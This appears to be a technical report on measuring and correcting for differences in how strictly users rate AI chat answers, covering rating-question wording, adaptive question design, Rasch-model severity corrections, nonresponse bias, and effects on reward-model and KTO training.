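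When a company tests two versions at the same time on randomly assigned users, both groups start with the same standards, so rising expectations don't bias the comparison at first. They might bias a long test, because users of the better version would get used to it and the gap in ratings would shrink.

There is little marketplace evidence for this kind of adaptation. The Amazon studies attribute the falling averages partly to early buyers being keener on the product and partly to older reviews becoming less useful, and neither explanation involves rising expectations. Filippas and colleagues considered whether private scores on the labour market had fallen because employers were becoming harsher in private, and rejected this explanation after several checks.

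The other adaptation is strategic. A user who believes her ratings shape her own assistant may rate answers to influence what she gets next. If the lenient rater in the running example wants more good answers and fewer ordinary ones, she should stop approving ordinary answers, even though they satisfy her. Suppose she rates as if her standard were 0.5, halfway between the two kinds. Her approval of ordinary answers drops from 88.1% to 37.8%, and her approval of good ones from 95.3% to 62.2%. Her ratings are now a poor measure of her satisfaction, but they separate the two kinds of answer by 24 percentage points, up from 7 when she rated sincerely.

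Strategic rating is less helpful when users disagree about what is good. Someone who slightly prefers short answers gains by giving a thumbs-down to every long one, and someone who slightly prefers long answers gains by doing the reverse. A company that trained one assistant on both users' ratings would wrongly conclude that its users strongly disagree. The incentive to rate this way should be weak when millions of people's ratings train one shared model, and stronger when an assistant adapts to each user.

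The switch from private to public scores on the labour market shows that raters pay attention to consequences. But those employers were protecting somebody else, and none of the marketplace studies tests how people rate when they are training a tool for themselves. A company could test this by telling a random half of its users that their ratings personalise the assistant, then comparing how often each half approves of similar answers. To check for rising expectations, it could show the same stored answers to new groups of users every few months, with a similar mix of newcomers and regulars each time.

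### Changing the words on the scale

A company can also deliberately change raters' standards by changing the question it asks. Garg and Johari tested this on the labour market for 90 days in the summer of 2018. Most clients who closed a job saw one extra optional question about the freelancer, and the site chose the version at random for each client. One version asked for a number from 0 to 5. Another asked the same question but offered adjectives, from "Terrible" and "Mediocre" up to "Phenomenal" and "Best possible freelancer!". Other versions asked clients to compare the freelancer with their expectations or with others they had hired. Each set of words had two negative choices, one neutral and three positive, so that clients could be kind without using the top answer. Nearly 67,000 clients submitted feedback.

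On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were a 5, while no more than 35.8% were in the top category on any verbal scale. When the six choices were scored from 0 to 5, ratings averaged 4.59 on the numeric scale and between 3.34 and 3.78 on the verbal scales.

The verbal ratings also better predicted whether clients would rehire a freelancer. Clients who chose "Best Freelancer I've Hired" rehired that person 1.56 times as often as average, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave a numeric 5. Part of this difference arises simply because a top category that holds a third of freelancers is more selective than one that holds four-fifths. That selectivity is also why the wording works, since it separates freelancers who would all get a 5 on the numeric scale. The numeric scale distinguished little among ratings below 5, since clients who gave any of them almost never rehired the freelancer.

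One variant told clients that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score. This hardly changed the ratings, which averaged 3.78 with the promise and 3.76 for the same question without it. The result is some evidence against the idea that clients inflate ratings to protect workers. But Garg and Johari added the promise only to a verbal scale, where clients could already be kind without choosing the top answer. The experiment doesn't show how the promise would have affected ratings on the numeric scale, where inflation was worst.

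The order of the answers mattered more. When the site shuffled them, the average fell from 3.76 to 3.46, because people tend to pick whatever comes first.

Ratings on the new scales did not visibly inflate during the 90 days, whereas ratings on the star scale launched in 2007 had risen by about 0.3 stars in its first three months. But Garg and Johari found that ratings drifted slowly upward among clients who rated at least ten jobs, and the drift could reach a full point after a hundred ratings. An assistant's heaviest users could give that many fairly quickly.

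In the threshold model, a harsher question raises everyone's standard. Suppose a chat company replaces its plain thumbs-up rating with "Was this answer excellent?" and standards rise by three units. The lenient users become as informative as the strict ones were, but the strict users, now at +4, reject nearly everything. With equal numbers of lenient and strict users, the company needs about 150 ratings per version to tell the ordinary assistant from the good one under either wording. A stricter question helps once the assistant is good enough to satisfy most people. If the versions have qualities of 2 and 3, for example, the harsher wording reduces the number of ratings needed per version from about 220 to 170.

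The wording also affects how long the results stay comparable. "Was this better than you expected?" ties every rating to expectations, so an assistant that improves steadily could score the same each year if expectations rise with it. Rising expectations have less effect on ratings against a fixed description, such as "I could use this answer without changes." Changing the wording breaks the comparison with earlier approval rates, unless the company runs both questions side by side for a while.

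### How strict a yes-or-no question should be

Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems*, work out how often items of each quality should get a positive rating so that ranking errors fall as fast as possible as ratings accumulate. They assume that the platform ranks items by their share of positive ratings.

If users approve the best of three items 50% of the time and the worst 10%, the three are easiest to tell apart when the middle one's approval rate is about 28%, slightly below the 30% midpoint. Approval rates near 10% vary less from sample to sample than rates near 50%, so the lower two rates can be closer together and still be as easy to tell apart as the upper two.

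The best pattern also depends on which items the platform wants to identify. A platform looking for its worst sellers should ask a question so easy that everyone in the top half gets at least 80% approval, which leaves most of the range for separating the bottom half. One looking for its best sellers should ask a much harder question. Garg and Johari call the vague thumbs question, which nearly everything passes, highly suboptimal for ranking items quickly. A chat company that mainly wants to catch failures can still use it, because failures are at the bottom of the ranking. A company choosing between two strong candidates for release needs a question that many of their answers fail.

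A company can't set approval rates directly, so it has to find wording that produces the rates it wants. Shan and colleagues describe how Garg and Johari did this with 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The workers judged ten short paragraphs that experts had already graded. Each question asked whether the paragraph was "[adjective] or better", with adjectives from "Abysmal" to "Phenomenal". Garg and Johari estimated how often each question produced a yes at each quality level, then found the mixture of questions that came closest to the ideal pattern. To rank all the paragraphs equally well, the mixture mostly used the "Fair" question, and to rank the top ones it used "Good" more. The fit was poor for the weakest paragraphs, because none of the questions separated those that the experts had ranked differently. A chat company could use the same method with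 chat answers graded by experts.

### Two buttons or a longer scale

Garg and Johari's labour-market results might be a reason to replace the thumbs with a six-point verbal scale, but more choices can add information only if raters use them and the extra distinctions mean something. On many platforms, raters use only the ends of a five-star scale, which turns it into a binary rating.

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, show that finer answers can even do harm. They study users who compare two items and say how strongly they prefer one. Under their model, counting only the direction of each preference recovers the true ranking faster than adding up the strengths. This is because the model assumes that how strongly people express a preference is unrelated to how far apart the items are, which makes the strengths pure noise. Xu and colleagues report support from a set of film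 ratings, but where people do express stronger preferences about bigger differences, discarding the strengths also discards information. Their result is also about comparisons, so it applies only loosely to ratings of single answers.

A practical reason to keep two buttons in chat is that few people click as it is, and a longer form would probably put off some of those who do. A company can still get finer information by showing different yes-or-no questions to different users. Each user clicks once, and the company learns how often answers pass an easy test and how often they pass a hard one.

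### Different questions for different users

Shan and colleagues prove that, in principle, asking two questions ranks items at least as well as asking one, and nearly always better. Suppose a share β of users approve an item under the original question. The platform instead asks half the users an easier question, under which a share 2β approve (everyone, once 2β passes 1), and the other half a harder one, under which a share 2β − 1 approve (nobody, while this is negative). The expected number of approvals stays the same, but the actual number varies less by chance. If β is 0.3, two ratings under the original question have a total variance of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. One rating under each new question has a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, all from the easier question, because everybody says no to the harder one.

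With an even mix of lenient and strict raters, 57.5% approve the ordinary assistant and 72.6% the good one. After the split, everyone approves both on the easier question. On the harder question, 15.0% approve the ordinary assistant and 45.3% the good one. The company now needs about 64 ratings per version instead of 150. Half of those 64 don't help compare the assistants, because they come from the easier question, which both always pass. A company that knew roughly how good its assistants were would therefore ask only the harder question. The split is useful when a platform has to rank items that vary widely in quality.

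The gap between the two assistants is 15 points under the original question and 30 under the harder one, so the harder question has to make users more discriminating as well as stricter. But rewording may only shift their standards. Suppose all raters have a standard of 0.5, and the company asks half of them an easier question that lowers it to −1 and the other half a harder one that raises it to 2. Separating ordinary from good answers then takes about 105 ratings per version, up from 62 with a single question, because neither standard is close to the quality of these answers. For versions with qualities of 3 and 4, however, the mixture reduces the number of ratings needed from about 360 to 200. A company that doesn't know where its assistant stands relative to its users' standards can therefore mix wordings to limit the number of ratings it might need.

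A platform can also ask a different question each time an item is rated. Shan and colleagues work out the best set of questions in an idealised case, where every question has an exact threshold and users answer without error. An item's quality is its rank, so an item with quality 0.7 is better than 70% of items. Each pair of items scores 1 if the ratings put it in the correct order, −1 if they put it in the wrong order and 0 if they tie, and ranking accuracy is the average score over all pairs.

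With k ratings per item, the best thresholds are evenly spaced. For k = 4 they lie at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which divides the items into five equal bands. An item at 0.7 passes three of the questions and fails the fourth, like everything else between 0.6 and 0.8. Items in different bands always come out in the right order, and items in the same band tie. Two random items share a band one time in five, so the accuracy is

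1 − 1/(k + 1) = 1 − 1/5 = 0.80

The platform does better still if it chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. This is a binary search like the one Villemaud and colleagues use to find a user's threshold, except that it looks for the item's quality, starting at 0.5. The item at 0.7 passes 0.5, fails 0.75, passes 0.625 and passes 0.6875, so it must lie between 0.6875 and 0.75. Four questions create sixteen bands in this way, and the accuracy is

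1 − 1/2ᵏ = 1 − 1/16 ≈ 0.94

To match this with questions fixed in advance, the platform would need fifteen ratings per item.

The gain disappears if the platform still ranks items by their number of positive ratings. The item at 0.7 got three, but an item at 0.45 would also get three, by failing the first question and passing the next three easier ones. Only the full sequence of answers shows that the item at 0.7 is better. Shan and colleagues prove that when items are ranked by a simple count, adaptive questions can never beat the 1 − 1/(k + 1) of fixed ones.

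Adaptive questions also can't be sent until earlier answers arrive. A compromise is to send questions in batches and adjust them between batches. The table compares the designs for four and ten ratings per item.

| Design | Accuracy, 4 ratings | Accuracy, 10 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Same question every time | at most 0.73 | at most 0.85 |
| Evenly spaced fixed questions | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Adaptive, in batches of two | 0.89 | 0.996 |
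| Fully adaptive | 0.94 | 0.999 |

Real users make mistakes, and these do more harm when the questions are adaptive. If the first rater wrongly says that the item at 0.7 falls below 0.5, every later question concerns the wrong half of the scale and the platform cannot recover. With fixed questions, one wrong answer changes the count by one. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that real questions have blurry thresholds, but leave open how quickly the gains shrink as the blur increases.

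### Versions and single answers

All of this requires several ratings of the same item, and a chat answer usually gets at most one. With k = 1, the fixed and adaptive designs are identical and have an accuracy of only 0.5. Asking raters a harder question would still change what a thumbs-up on a single answer means.

A version of an assistant can collect thousands of ratings, so a company can treat the version as the item and show its users a mixture of questions. It doesn't need to know any individual's standard, as long as it assigns users to versions at random. Shan and colleagues note that the comparison then depends on the whole population's average response to each question. That average changes more gradually with quality because users differ and because one version's answers vary, since even a good assistant gives some bad ones. The accuracies in the table are therefore upper limits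 that a real comparison of versions would not reach.

Batches suit this setting well. If both versions get 95% approval in the first week, the company can switch to a harder question in the second week. It then has to compare the versions' ratings separately for each question, because 60% on the hard question may be a better result than 95% on the easy one.

Both versions of the assistant also need to be rated with the same mix of questions. Suppose the company uses the plain thumbs for the ordinary assistant and "Was this answer excellent?" for the good one, which raises raters' standards by three units. With an even mix of raters, the ordinary assistant scores 57.5% and the good one 27.4%.

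## Estimating each rater's standard and correcting for it

A company that has already collected ratings from different mixes of lenient and strict users can try to correct for the difference. It estimates how strict each user is, adjusts their ratings accordingly and compares the adjusted ratings. Testing organisations have long done this with the examiners who mark essays, and in 2026 several research groups applied the same methods to ratings of AI output.

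### Fitting the model

The usual tool is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. In its basic form, which Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, set out, the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. For thumbs ratings, quality takes the place of ability and the user's standard takes the place of difficulty:

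log-odds of a thumbs-up = quality − standard

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a thumbs-up to the chance of a thumbs-down. This is the sigmoid formula from the running example written another way, but the company now has to work out the standards from the clicks.

Suppose a lenient user and a strict user have each rated 100 answers. The lenient user mostly used the ordinary assistant, and the strict user mostly used the good one.

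| User | Ordinary assistant | Good assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70 of 80 approved | 19 of 20 approved |
| Strict | 5 of 20 approved | 40 of 80 approved |
| Both together | 75% | 59% |

The good assistant looks 16 points worse because most of its ratings came from the strict user. To correct this, the company assigns a quality to each version and a standard to each user. It can't assign a separate quality to each answer, since most chat answers get one rating at most. Only differences between these numbers matter, so it sets the ordinary assistant's quality to 0. Software then finds the three remaining numbers that make the observed clicks most probable: 1.08 for the good assistant's quality, −1.94 for the lenient user's standard and 1.08 for the strict user's. The true values in the running example are 1, −2 and 1, so the good assistant's estimated lead is about right. With only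 200 ratings, though, that lead has a standard error of 0.50, so a lead of 0.2 or 2 would also be compatible with the data.

The company can turn these numbers back into approval rates by predicting what each assistant would score if both users had rated it equally often. The ordinary assistant gets 56% and the good one 73%. The company could instead use a "fair average", the score expected from a rater of average severity, as *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) does for language learners' essays. Here, that rater would be halfway between the two users, with a standard of −0.43, and would approve 61% of ordinary answers and 82% of good ones. Both methods rank the assistants correctly, but they give different percentages because the sigmoid is curved, so a company should pick one and use it consistently.

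The Rasch model also allows the assistants to be compared without estimating anyone's standard. Among users who rated one answer from each assistant and approved only one of the two, the approved answer comes from the good assistant 73.1% of the time, whether the user is lenient or strict. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same figure for a direct comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* lists this kind of independence, called specific objectivity, among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status in measurement. However, the method can't use pairs where the user approved both answers or neither. Lenient users approve exactly one of the two only 16% of the time, compared with 50% for strict users.

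When ratings have more than two levels, or raters answer several questions, the many-facet Rasch model adds terms for these. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

where Pₖ is the chance that the rater chooses level k. The quality of the output is θ, the difficulty of the question is δ, the rater's severity is ρ, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of the step from level k − 1 to level k, which in their version can differ between raters. Thumbs have only one step, so a chat company can drop τ. It may still want δ if it has changed the wording of its question. "Was this answer excellent?", which raised everyone's standard by three units in the earlier example, would have a δ three units above that of the plain thumbs. The company can estimate this difference and subtract it if some users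 have answered both wordings about the same version.

### Users with few ratings

If a user has rated three ordinary answers and disliked them all, raising her estimated standard always improves the model's predictions of her ratings, so the best-fitting standard is infinite. Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, starting each user's estimate at the average and adjusting it based on their ratings.

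Suppose users' standards follow a bell curve with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the values for equal numbers of lenient and strict users. After one thumbs-down on an ordinary answer, a user's most probable standard is 0.40. After three such ratings it is 1.14, and after thirty it is 2.93.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) estimated raters' baselines from about two and a half ratings per person. The study used Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X where users write notes that add context to misleading posts and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Li and Bakker ran a language model that wrote notes for three months and compared them with human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Their statistical model gave each rater a baseline and shrank it toward the average. On a scale from 0 (not helpful)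 to 1 (helpful), raters' baselines had a standard deviation of 0.160 and the notes' own scores had one of 0.196, so ratings depended nearly as much on the rater as on the note.

Shrinkage can also distort a comparison if a company applies it to the things it wants to compare. The platform's algorithm pulls each note's score towards zero, and notes with few ratings stay closer to zero. The language model often posted later than people did, and its notes averaged 60 ratings, against 110 for human notes. Only 13% of its notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18% of human notes, although individual raters in the political centre scored its notes about 10 points higher. When Li and Bakker kept only the people who had rated every note on a post, the language model's notes scored higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18), but this left only 13% of the ratings. The same distortion could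 affect a chat company's comparison of an established version with a new one that has few ratings. It is safer to shrink only the estimates of users' standards, not those of the versions' quality.

### Checking the fit

To find out whether a user behaves as the model predicts, the company compares each click (1 for up, 0 for down) with its predicted probability p:

standardised residual = (click − p) / √(p(1 − p))

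When a lenient user rejects a good answer, the residual is −4.5, because the model gave that click a less than 5% chance. The average of a user's squared residuals, known as outfit, should be close to 1. Cong and colleagues ran such checks on ratings of news summaries, and their main findings still held when they dropped the raters who fitted badly.

A strict user passes this check because the model predicts her thumbs-down clicks, but a user with different tastes fails it. For example, the earlier user who prefers short answers approves 88% of ordinary answers and 50% of good ones. If she rates both kinds equally often, the model gives her a standard of −0.35 and predicts that she will approve 59% of ordinary answers and 79% of good ones. Her outfit is about 1.4, and her residuals show that she ranks the two kinds in the opposite order. Someone who clicks at random is harder to detect. His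 outfit is only 1.13 in this example, and the company would need more than a hundred of his ratings to notice.

In 2023, the BlenderBot 3x developers tried to find unreliable raters with a filter that compared each click with what most people would have done. Such a filter can remove honest users who are strict. The fit check spares them because it compares each click with the model's prediction for that user, given her standard.

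Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 2.5% of raters at each end and using the results to retrain them. A chat company can't retrain its users, but it can read a flagged user's conversations before deciding whether to drop her ratings.

### Telling a lenient user from a well-served one

The correction worked because both users had rated both assistants. Suppose instead that the lenient user rated only the ordinary assistant, approving 88.1% of its answers, and the strict user rated only the good one, approving 50.0%. Then the ordinary assistant's quality is 2 units above the lenient user's standard, and the good assistant's quality is exactly at the strict user's standard. If the strict user's standard is 3 units higher than the lenient user's, the good assistant is better by 1 unit. If it is 2 units higher, the assistants are equally good, and if both users have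 the same standard, the good assistant is 2 units worse. All three cases fit the ratings perfectly, and more ratings of the same kind would not show which is true.

Shrinkage makes the problem easy to miss because the software still returns an answer. The data can't separate the users' standards from the assistants' quality, so the software assigns both users the average standard and estimates that the good assistant is 2 units worse.

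Most chat data have this weakness, since people rate only their own conversations. A user who approves 88.1% of the answers she rates may be lenient and get ordinary answers, or she may have a standard of 0 and get answers of quality 2, perhaps because she asks easy questions. A hundred more ratings of her conversations with the same version would measure her approval rate more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

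One solution is to have different people rate the same answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per output. They add that this isn't enough if one group of raters scores a set of outputs that nobody else sees, because that group's standards can't then be compared with anyone else's. A small shared set can make the comparison possible even for a very large group. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated for hatefulness. The hatefulness scale relies on 70 reference comments with more than 200 annotations each.

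A chat company could similarly ask some of its users to rate twenty stored answers. Twenty ratings would estimate a user's standard with a standard error of 0.45 at best, which is enough to tell the lenient user from the strict one but not to detect small differences. The users would also be rating answers to other people's questions, and they may be less demanding about those than about answers to their own.

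Randomly assigning users to versions avoids most of this work, because the average standard is then the same for both versions apart from chance. The company can also switch each user between versions at random, so that everyone rates both. Comparing a user's ratings of the two versions then cancels out her standard and the difficulty of her questions. The company still won't know whether a user is lenient or well served, but it doesn't need to know that to compare the versions.

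### What studies of raters have found

Standards differ much more among some kinds of rater than others. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared language models that mark student essays with trained human markers. On 1,400 English essays in four sets, the two people who marked each set differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the spread among 11 language models was 15% to 33%. On 977 Portuguese essays marked out of 1,000, the harshest of 12 models averaged 219 points below the most lenient. All 12 correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), because a correlation ignores any constant difference. Gaps this large aren't inevitable, since *Judging the Judges*, a smaller comparison, found that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity. But a company that uses a language model in place of user ratings still has to measure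 the model's standard.

The 1% gap between professional markers is probably a poor guide to chat users, who aren't trained to rate. The volunteers on X are more like chat users.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish examined whether correcting for severity changes a ranking of AI systems. They reanalysed 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for a study of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 19 sources, including differently trained language models, human writers, and a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. The raters gave each summary four scores from 1 to 7, for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

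T5 had the highest raw average among the language models, and the best model trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback outranked all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters had scored them.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to fit one model to all 19 sources, but the data could not determine its parameters, so they fitted each source separately. Each fit sets its own zero point, so comparing quality across sources requires an assumption about how the zero points relate. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of every article they worked on, so severe raters should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. It is unclear why removing their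 severity would reorder the sources so much. There is also no independent measure of quality to show which ranking is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept.

Sunkavalli could check corrected scores against human ones. Taking the human scores as correct, one severe model wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600. Subtracting the model's average severity, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, cut wrongful fails to 10% of all essays but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so the model still got about a quarter of the decisions wrong. The correction removed the model's average severity but not its disagreements with human markers about particular essays.

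Some of those disagreements are systematic, so a single number can't describe the rater. On two of the four English essay sets, the language models were harsher on good essays than on weak ones. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate hateful comments, a model's severity depended on the group that a comment attacked in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. On X, politically neutral raters scored the language model's notes about 10 points above human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point above. Correcting for the standard doesn't remove these differences, which this report calls differences in taste.

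### Standards that change within one person

The basic model gives each user one fixed standard. If a user's standard varies with her mood, the correction still partly works. Suppose her standard is −2 when she is relaxed and +1 when she is in a hurry, and she is in each state half the time. She approves 57.5% of ordinary answers and 72.6% of good ones. From these rates, the model would estimate that the good answers are better by 0.67 units. The true difference is 1 unit, so the estimate is a third too small but has the right sign.

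A change in her standard causes a much larger error when it coincides with a new version. If she rates the ordinary assistant while relaxed and the good one a month later while under pressure at work, her approval falls from 88.1% to 50.0%. Because the model treats her standard as fixed, it estimates that the new assistant is 2 units worse.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about paid annotators who compare pairs of answers. Shifts in a rater's state average out if they are independent and centred on her usual judgement, but not if stressful working conditions push many raters the same way for months. A rater's standard cancels out when she compares two answers, so their concern is that stress changes which answer she prefers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it and have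 no measurements yet.

Users' expectations can also affect their ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gave people different descriptions of the language model they were about to use, and had raters who didn't know the descriptions score some of the resulting work. It concluded that users' evaluations reflect expectations more than performance. This suggests that an advertising campaign for a new version could change its ratings even if its answers stayed the same.

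More elaborate models let the rater change over time. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, add a contrast term, so a rating can depend on the quality of whatever the rater judged just before. They also let each rater's ability to tell good from bad change gradually over a session, perhaps through practice or tiredness. Other models let severity drift. All of these models need many ratings from each person in a known order, and a company has that data only for its heaviest users.

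For everyone else, the company can run both versions during the same weeks, or check for drift by having the same raters score the same answers again. Sunkavalli tested re-scoring with successive versions of language models as the raters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Re-marking 20 essays detected four of the five shifts between versions at least 86% of the time, but the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. People are harder to test this way because they may remember what they clicked.

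### Answers that nobody rated

So far the correction has covered only submitted ratings. A company that wants to know how many users are satisfied also has to allow for the ones who stayed silent. Morandi and Viswanathan show why this is hard. The company observes two rates:

share of answers with a thumbs-up = satisfaction × response rate of satisfied users

share of answers with a thumbs-down = (1 − satisfaction) × response rate of dissatisfied users

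That makes two equations with three unknowns. Suppose 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, so the approval rate is 33%. True satisfaction could be 30%, 70% or many other values:

| True satisfaction | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click | Dissatisfied relative to satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 0.86 times as likely |
| 50% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 2 times as likely |
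| 70% | 7.1% | 33.3% | 4.7 times as likely |

Morandi and Viswanathan get around this by adding assumptions about how people click. Their hierarchical Bayesian model sorts conversations into topics and estimates, for each topic, satisfaction and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users click. It pulls the estimates for topics with little data towards those for the others. Its priors assume that about 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, but allow for either figure to be wrong.

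They tested the model on public data in which GPT-4 had scored each answer, counting a score of 7 or more out of 10 as a satisfied user. True satisfaction was 62.5%. They then hid the scores and simulated clicks, making dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond. The approval rate was 26%, and reweighting the topics by their true size raised it only to 38%. The full model estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The interval contains the true rate but is so wide that it would rarely be enough to make a business decision.

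The method also depends on its starting assumptions being roughly right. The typical ratio in the simulation was about 3, close to the assumed 2.5. When Morandi and Viswanathan made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to click, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points, while the plain approval rate was off by only 2.5. The user in the running example clicks twenty times as readily when annoyed, which is far above the assumed ratio, so the method would correct too little for a population of users like her.

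A randomised test can supply the missing equation. Suppose the company also runs a second version, which gets a thumbs-up on 6% of answers and a thumbs-down on 8%. If satisfied users click at the same rate with both versions, and so do dissatisfied users, there are four equations and four unknowns. The only solution is that 10% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users click, so satisfaction is 50% with the first version and 60% with the second. But the estimates are sensitive to small errors. If the second version's thumbs-down rate were 8.5%, they would fall to 43% and 51%, so the company would need tens of thousands of answers per version.

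Morandi and Viswanathan tried a similar shortcut with topics instead of versions, assuming that every topic had the same two response rates. It gave 85%, which was too high, because the simulated response rates differed between topics. The assumption is more plausible for two randomly assigned versions, unless one of them changes the buttons.

The most direct remedy is to ask for ratings on a random sample of answers and get most of the users asked to reply. This measures satisfaction without a statistical model, and the company can use the results to estimate how readily each group clicks unprompted. But a satisfaction rate of 70% could mean good answers or lenient users, so the company still needs to correct for users' standards when comparing groups.

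### Strictness as information

Strict users may have good reasons for their low ratings. Some are experts who notice mistakes that others miss, and some are getting worse answers than everyone else. If a company corrects for their strictness, it may discard the most useful information in their ratings.

This is a serious problem for users who get worse answers. Suppose the assistant is poor at a certain language, and its speakers get answers of quality −3. They have the lenient standard of −2, so they approve 26.9% of answers, the same share that a strict user approves of ordinary ones. If the company's correction assumes that everyone gets equally good answers, it will label these users strict and add back 3 units, which hides the bad service. The company can check whether they are strict by showing them the stored answers, translated well. If they approve 88% of the ordinary ones, they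 aren't strict, and the assistant is giving them worse answers. Without a check of this kind, a company shouldn't correct a whole group's ratings for strictness.

The objection is weaker for experts when the company is comparing versions. Suppose a new version writes more persuasively but makes more mistakes. Most users see quality rise from 0 to 1, while an expert with a standard of −0.5 sees it fall from 0 to −1, so her approval drops from 62% to 38%. Subtracting a constant from her ratings doesn't change the size of that drop, so the correction preserves her verdict on the new version. Other users' ratings still outweigh hers because there are very few experts, but that would happen without any correction too.

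Some evidence suggests that experts differ from other raters in more than strictness. Cong and colleagues estimated the quality of summaries from ratings by three experts and five crowdworkers, correcting for each person's severity, and compared these estimates with those from seven of the larger language models in their study. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.41 with all eight people and 0.69 with the experts alone. Agreement with language models doesn't prove that the experts were right, but if the crowdworkers had differed only in severity, leaving them out should not have changed the estimates so much.

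A company can estimate quality separately for different groups of raters. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* does this with yes-or-no judgements of racism in texts. It sorts annotators into clusters that share a perspective, then gives each text a separate score for each cluster and each annotator their own threshold. A chat company could do the same for lawyers or programmers if enough of them rate the same versions. If the lawyers' estimate falls while everyone else's rises, someone should read the answers the lawyers rejected.

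## Training on ratings from people with different standards

A company can also train on the ratings without first correcting them for users' standards. This may teach the assistant the wrong things, depending on whether the company uses a reward model or trains the policy directly, as with KTO, and whether lenient and strict users ask the same questions and see the same kinds of answers.

### When every answer to a prompt scores lower

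Suppose strict users mostly ask about law and lenient users mostly ask for recipes. A reward model trained on their ratings will score legal answers lower than recipes, even if the assistant is equally good at both. By itself this does no harm, because the policy can only change its answer to a given question, and the strict standard lowers the scores of all answers to a legal question.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the formula for the policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty:

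π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward and π_ref is the reference model. Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1. If a strict standard lowers the reward of every answer to a prompt by 3 units, the exponentials and Z(x) all shrink by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same.

In the threshold model, the log-odds of approval equal quality minus standard. If a company uses the log-odds as its reward, a stricter standard lowers every answer's score by the same amount, so good answers score 1 unit above ordinary ones for both lenient and strict users. Users who click mainly when annoyed also lower the log-odds of every answer by the same amount, which leaves this gap unchanged.

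### Approval as the reward

A company might instead use the predicted chance of approval as the reward, since a classifier trained on thumbs estimates exactly that. The user's standard then no longer cancels out. The reward gap between a good answer and an ordinary one is 0.072 on lenient users' prompts and 0.231 on strict users'. Training multiplies the odds of a good answer, relative to an ordinary one, by exp(gap / β). With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 2-fold for lenient users and 10-fold for strict ones. If the reference model gave good answers half the time, the trained policy would give them 67% of the time to lenient users and 91% to strict users. These figures, and those for the repairs below, come from applying the formula to the running example, not from an experiment.

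Training pushes the assistant toward better responses for both groups, but lenient users get much less of the improvement. The problem grows as the assistant gets better. When the choice is between responses of quality 2 and 3, training raises the odds of the better one 4.5-fold on strict users' prompts and only 1.1-fold on lenient users' prompts.

If both groups ask the same questions, the reward model can't distinguish lenient users from strict ones. It predicts 57.5% approval for ordinary answers and 72.6% for good ones. Training then raises the odds of a good answer about 4.5-fold for both groups.

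Developers often adjust rewards before using them, for example by sampling several answers to each prompt and subtracting their average reward. The table shows the gap between good and ordinary answers after each adjustment, assuming both are equally common.

| Reward | Gap on lenient users' prompts | Gap on strict users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval | 0.072 | 0.231 |
| Chance of approval, minus the prompt's average | 0.072 | 0.231 |
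| The same, divided by the prompt's standard deviation | 2 | 2 |
| Log-odds of approval | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting the average makes training steadier without changing the best policy, because the average is the same for every answer to a prompt. Reinforcement learning typically raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. Without the subtraction, an ordinary answer to a lenient user has a reward of 0.88, so training raises its probability nearly as much as a good answer's, and the difference emerges only over many samples. After the subtraction, the ordinary answer has a reward of −0.036 and the good one +0.036.

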